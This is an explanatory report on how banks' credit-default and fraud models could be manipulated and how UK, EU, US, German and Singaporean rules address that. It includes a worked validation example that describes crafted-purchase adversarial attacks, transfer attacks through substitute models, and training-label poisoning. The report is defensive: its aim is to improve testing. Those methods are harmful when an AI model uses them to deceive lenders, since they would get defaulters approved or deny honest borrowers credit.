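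The PRA has two further expectations that would help against manipulation. It expects sensitivity testing, defined as evaluating a model's output over a range of inputs or parameters, both during and after development. It also expects banks to verify that the code running a model is accurate, controlled and auditable. An engineer who swapped the embedding table of an approved network would breach that control, and a bank that enforced it would probably notice.

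Like US supervisors, the PRA defines model risk as harm from errors or inappropriate use, so its tests do not assume an adversary. Sensitivity testing can therefore miss an attack. In the contest over the credit default model, ten random changes to a history did not lower the plain network's ROC AUC, so a validator who varied the inputs at random would have called the network stable. Ten deliberately chosen changes more than halved its ROC AUC.

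The inventory's "operating boundaries" have a similar weakness. The PRA uses the term for the range of data on which a bank fitted the model, and treats predictions outside it as riskier. An attacker can craft a history of small purchases at common merchants that lies well inside the range.

### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it lists by use. The list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores. It excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, and it does not mention models that predict whether a customer will leave. The credit entry also does not cover models that score only companies.

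Under Article 15, a high-risk system must be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree throughout its life, and must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. The article then names particular attacks. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to:

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, the manipulation of pretrained components;
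- adversarial examples;
- attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

This list of attacks matches much of the NIST taxonomy and comes close to describing the attacks in the studies of transaction models. An applicant who buys things to look reliable sends the model an input designed to make it err. It is less clear whether that applicant is an "unauthorised third party", since customers are entitled to use their own accounts. The list doesn't require the attacker to be unauthorised, so it most likely covers crafted purchases too, but no court has settled the point.

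The words "where appropriate" give a provider a lot of discretion. The article sets no minimum attack strength, no limit on added purchases and no required score. Lawmakers expected technical standards to supply these details, but the standards are late, which contributed to the change in the start date.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for listed uses such as credit scoring. These duties now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent website's table of the amendments. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that credit assessment is among the postponed uses. The website's table lists no change to Article 15 or to the exclusion of fraud detection.

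Many models already in use may remain exempt from these duties for longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, a system on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under them only if somebody substantially modifies it after that date. A bank that introduced a default model in 2026 and retrained the same design on fresh data every year could argue that it had never substantially modified the system, but it could hardly argue this if it replaced gradient boosting with a transformer.

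A bank that develops its own credit model and uses it under its own name is the provider and has to meet Article 15 itself. If it buys a finished system, the supplier is the provider, but the bank has to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. A bank that builds its model on a bought component, such as a pretrained network, is also the provider, and the Act requires a written agreement in which the component's supplier commits to giving the information and technical access the bank needs. This requirement doesn't cover most components that developers release free under an open-source licence. The American guidance only notes that suppliers often withhold such information and access.

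Providers of credit-scoring systems check their own compliance, without an outside assessor. National financial supervisors can then inspect the systems, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The exclusion of fraud detection makes some sense given the Act's aim of protecting people's health, safety and rights. A credit model can wrongly deny somebody a loan, and lawmakers did not want to burden systems that protect customers from theft. But the exclusion looks odd from a security standpoint, because it leaves the attacks with the best-documented real counterparts outside the only law that mentions them. Stripe's card testers and the thieves near Amazon's threshold already adapt to fraud models, and there is no comparable public evidence about borrowers and default models.

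### Security testing and incident reports under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks and most other financial companies since 17 January 2025, covers information technology in general, including fraud models. It requires banks to identify their systems, protect the data in them, control and record every software change, and keep a register of contracts with technology suppliers.

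At least once a year, a bank must test all systems that support critical or important functions. DORA lists possible methods, such as vulnerability scans, source code reviews, scenario-based tests, and penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. Larger or more important banks must also undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, in which testers use the methods of real attackers against the bank's live systems.

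These tests can check several assumptions in the research. A penetration test can show whether an intruder could copy the file that holds the credit default model, which would give a black-box attacker white-box access. It can show whether somebody could rewrite records in the data feed, as contestants could in the credit default contest. It could also show whether an employee could relabel training data without leaving a trace.

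Crafted purchases fit DORA less well. A borrower who buys groceries to improve a score does not break into any system, and a standard security test would not simulate this. A bank could write a test scenario that includes such purchases, but DORA neither prevents nor requires it.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a company's systems and harms its data or services. A bank must report major incidents to its supervisor. Rules published in February 2025 require a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major and at most 24 hours after discovering it. The bank must then send a fuller report within 72 hours of the notice, and a final one within a month of the fuller report.

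An insider who tampered with training data would compromise the integrity of the bank's data, so the bank would have to report a sufficiently serious case under DORA. It probably would not have to report a ring of borrowers who deceived the default model with genuine purchases, because every system worked as designed. Supervisors could therefore miss such attacks even if banks reported everything DORA requires.

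DORA's rules for suppliers cover continuing digital services. They clearly apply to a company that hosts a scoring service for a bank, but may not apply to one that sells a finished model file and has no further involvement.

### Guidance from Germany and Singapore

Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, published non-binding guidance in December 2025 on technology risks in the use of AI. BaFin explains which of DORA's existing duties apply at each stage of an AI system's life. This treats a model and its training data as part of the bank's technology, so protecting them becomes ordinary security work. The approach helps most against tampering and theft, which DORA's terms already cover.

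In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, proposed guidelines on managing AI risk. They cover AI across the financial sector, including generative models. They ask companies to keep an inventory of their AI, rate each use by its importance, and apply controls throughout a system's life, including testing and cybersecurity. The guidelines would therefore cover both a Singaporean bank's fraud detector and its default model, whereas the EU treats the two differently.

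In the United States, the FDIC has asked banks how it should reform its examinations of their technology. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the questions cover software patches, ransomware and responses to AI threats. The request describes AI mainly as a tool that attackers use against a bank's systems. Banks and researchers could respond by suggesting that examiners also ask about attacks on a bank's own models, which would be a natural addition.

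### A worked example: validating a default model

Suppose a bank wants to use a transformer to predict a customer's risk of default from their last 300 payments, and to refuse a loan when that risk is too high. The bank's validators have checked the model's accuracy on recent customers and now want to know how well it resists manipulation. The figures that follow are invented.

The validators need borrowers whom the new model should refuse. A bank knows who defaulted only among people it lent to, so the validators take 1,000 customers whom the previous model approved and who later defaulted. The new model would have refused 600 of them.

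The first test limits the attacker to what a customer can do. The validators use the model itself to search for purchases that lower the risk score. They may only append purchases to the end of a history, in real categories and with possible times, and may spend no more than €200 per customer. They repeat the search with limits of one, three, five and ten purchases. As a comparison, they add the same number of random purchases. The result for each limit k is

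s_k = refused defaulters whom the model now approves / refused defaulters.

If five chosen purchases get 240 of the 600 borrowers approved, s_5 is 0.40. If five random purchases get 18 approved, the comparison figure is 0.03, so most of the effect comes from the choice of purchases. Ordinary sensitivity testing would have missed this effect because it resembles the random version. If no borrowers had been approved, the validators could be 95% confident that the true approval rate for that attack was below about 3/600, or 0.5%, but a better attack might still work.

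In the second test, the bank gives a separate team of attackers a few thousand old histories, but not the model or any details of its design. The team trains a recurrent network and a gradient boosting model as substitutes, builds an attack on each, and hands over the finished histories. The validators run them through the real model once. Suppose 132 of the 600 histories pass when the attack is built on the recurrent network (22%), and 30 pass when it is built on the boosting model (5%). An attacker with the real model gets 40% through, so the bank can see how much protection it gets from keeping the model secret and would lose if the model leaked.

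If the bank uses a filter that removes suspicious payments, the validators have to repeat both tests with it in place. In the first test, they would keep only purchases that the filter accepts.

The third test checks the provenance of the data and the model. The validators confirm that the file in live use is the one the bank approved and, if they can, repeat the training run from the stored data. They also compare a sample of the default labels with the original loan records. If somebody has altered a share r of the labels, a random sample of n finds at least one with probability

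1 − (1 − r)^n.

If 10% of the loans are poisoned, as in the attack by Kovtun and colleagues, a sample of 50 will include at least one poisoned loan more than 99% of the time. If only 0.1% are poisoned, a sample of 50 will include one only about 5% of the time, and validators need to check about 3,000 loans for a 95% chance of finding one. Since a backdoor might need only a small number of poisoned records, automatically comparing every label with the original records is safer where those records allow it.

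Lastly, the validators check whether the bank's usual monitoring would notice an attack. Many lenders compare the current spread of scores with the spread at approval, using the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (a_i − e_i) · ln(a_i / e_i)

Here e_i is the expected share of applicants in score band i and a_i is the current share. Lenders commonly treat a value above 0.1 as a warning. Suppose 100,000 people apply, the model normally refuses 20% of them, and 500 who would have been refused use crafted purchases to get approval. The refused share falls to 19.5% and the approved share rises from 80% to 80.5%. With these two bands,

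PSI = (−0.005) · ln(0.195/0.200) + 0.005 · ln(0.805/0.800) ≈ 0.00016.

This is less than 1/600 of the warning level, so the bank would see nothing unusual. If all 500 borrowers defaulted, the default rate among approved customers would later rise, for example from 2.0% to 2.6%. The bank could notice a rise that large, but it would take up to a year to appear, and the bank might blame a worse economy. Retraining would then help somewhat, because the crafted histories would be correctly labeled by that point and would serve as a form of adversarial training. The attackers could still look for other purchases.

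The table shows which texts call for each test. The AI Act column applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027.

| Test | US guidance, 2026 | UK principles, 2023 text | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen purchases, with the model | Not mentioned | Sensitivity testing, but not with inputs chosen to deceive | AI Act: measures against adversarial examples, where appropriate |
| Hidden model, attacked through substitutes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No specific test; results could support a claim to meet Article 15 |
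| Provenance of data and model | Review of data quality, and of a supplier's development data | Suitable, documented data; controlled and auditable code | AI Act: origin of data, measures against poisoning. DORA: control of software changes |
| Monitoring of scores and outcomes | Recommended | Expected | AI Act: monitoring after the system enters use |

No law or supervisory text requires the first two tests in the form described. The provenance check has the most support, because ordinary controls also aim to prevent tampering with records or code.

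### Whether the existing rules are enough

In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, acknowledges that federal guidance stopped short of issuing rules on AI, but argues that examiners already have tools to check that these systems operate safely. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports similar views from regulated companies in late 2025. Most participants did not yet see a need for detailed rules on AI, and several praised SS1/23 as practical.

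There are good reasons for this view. General principles already require banks to check whether a model is fit for its purpose, and a lending model that any applicant can fool for €200 is not. A competent validator could run every test in the example under the existing texts. Detailed rules might also do harm. In FraudBench, the weaker test made a fragile loan model look safe. If a supervisor had prescribed that test, banks would have passed it and stopped looking for weaknesses.

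Nobody has publicly documented a case in which crafted transactions fooled a bank's neural network. A bank bears most of the loss when a borrower deceives it, so it has reason to test its models for this weakness even if no supervisor orders it to.

The argument that the rules leave a gap is based on how banks divide the work. Validators test whether a model predicts well, and security staff test whether outsiders can break into systems. Neither group would catch a purchase crafted to fool the model, because the wrong prediction looks like an ordinary mistake and no system has failed. If a rule doesn't mention manipulation, neither group is responsible for testing for it.

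Testing a model's average performance on ordinary or randomly altered histories also reveals almost nothing about its worst performance on histories chosen by an attacker, as the credit default contest showed. Some participants in the Bank of England's discussions had a related worry that traditional validation would not last as generative AI and agents spread. They wanted more emphasis on testing what systems do and on setting limits around them. Such testing could easily include attacks, though the summary of the discussions does not mention them.

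The incentive argument is also weaker for some attacks than for others. When a thief gets past a fraud detector, the cardholder may spend weeks recovering the money. When an attack makes honest borrowers look risky, the bank denies them loans and may never discover the mistake.

In the United States, regulators are demanding less of banks. The agencies dropped sensitivity analysis from the guidance and stopped criticising banks that don't follow it. FedScoop reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged regulators to reverse policy changes that limit examiners' powers, because she believes the changes make banks more vulnerable to cyber threats. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must face the risks of generative AI whether or not regulators issue definitive guidance. That is sound advice, but it leaves each bank to decide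 how thoroughly to examine those risks.

Both sides could accept a modest addition to the validation guidance. Supervisors could expect banks to test any model whose inputs customers or outsiders can influence, using inputs chosen to deceive it, and to record what the tester was allowed to change. Banks would still choose the test method. Examiners could then compare the records and would learn for the first time how often banks' own models fail such tests.
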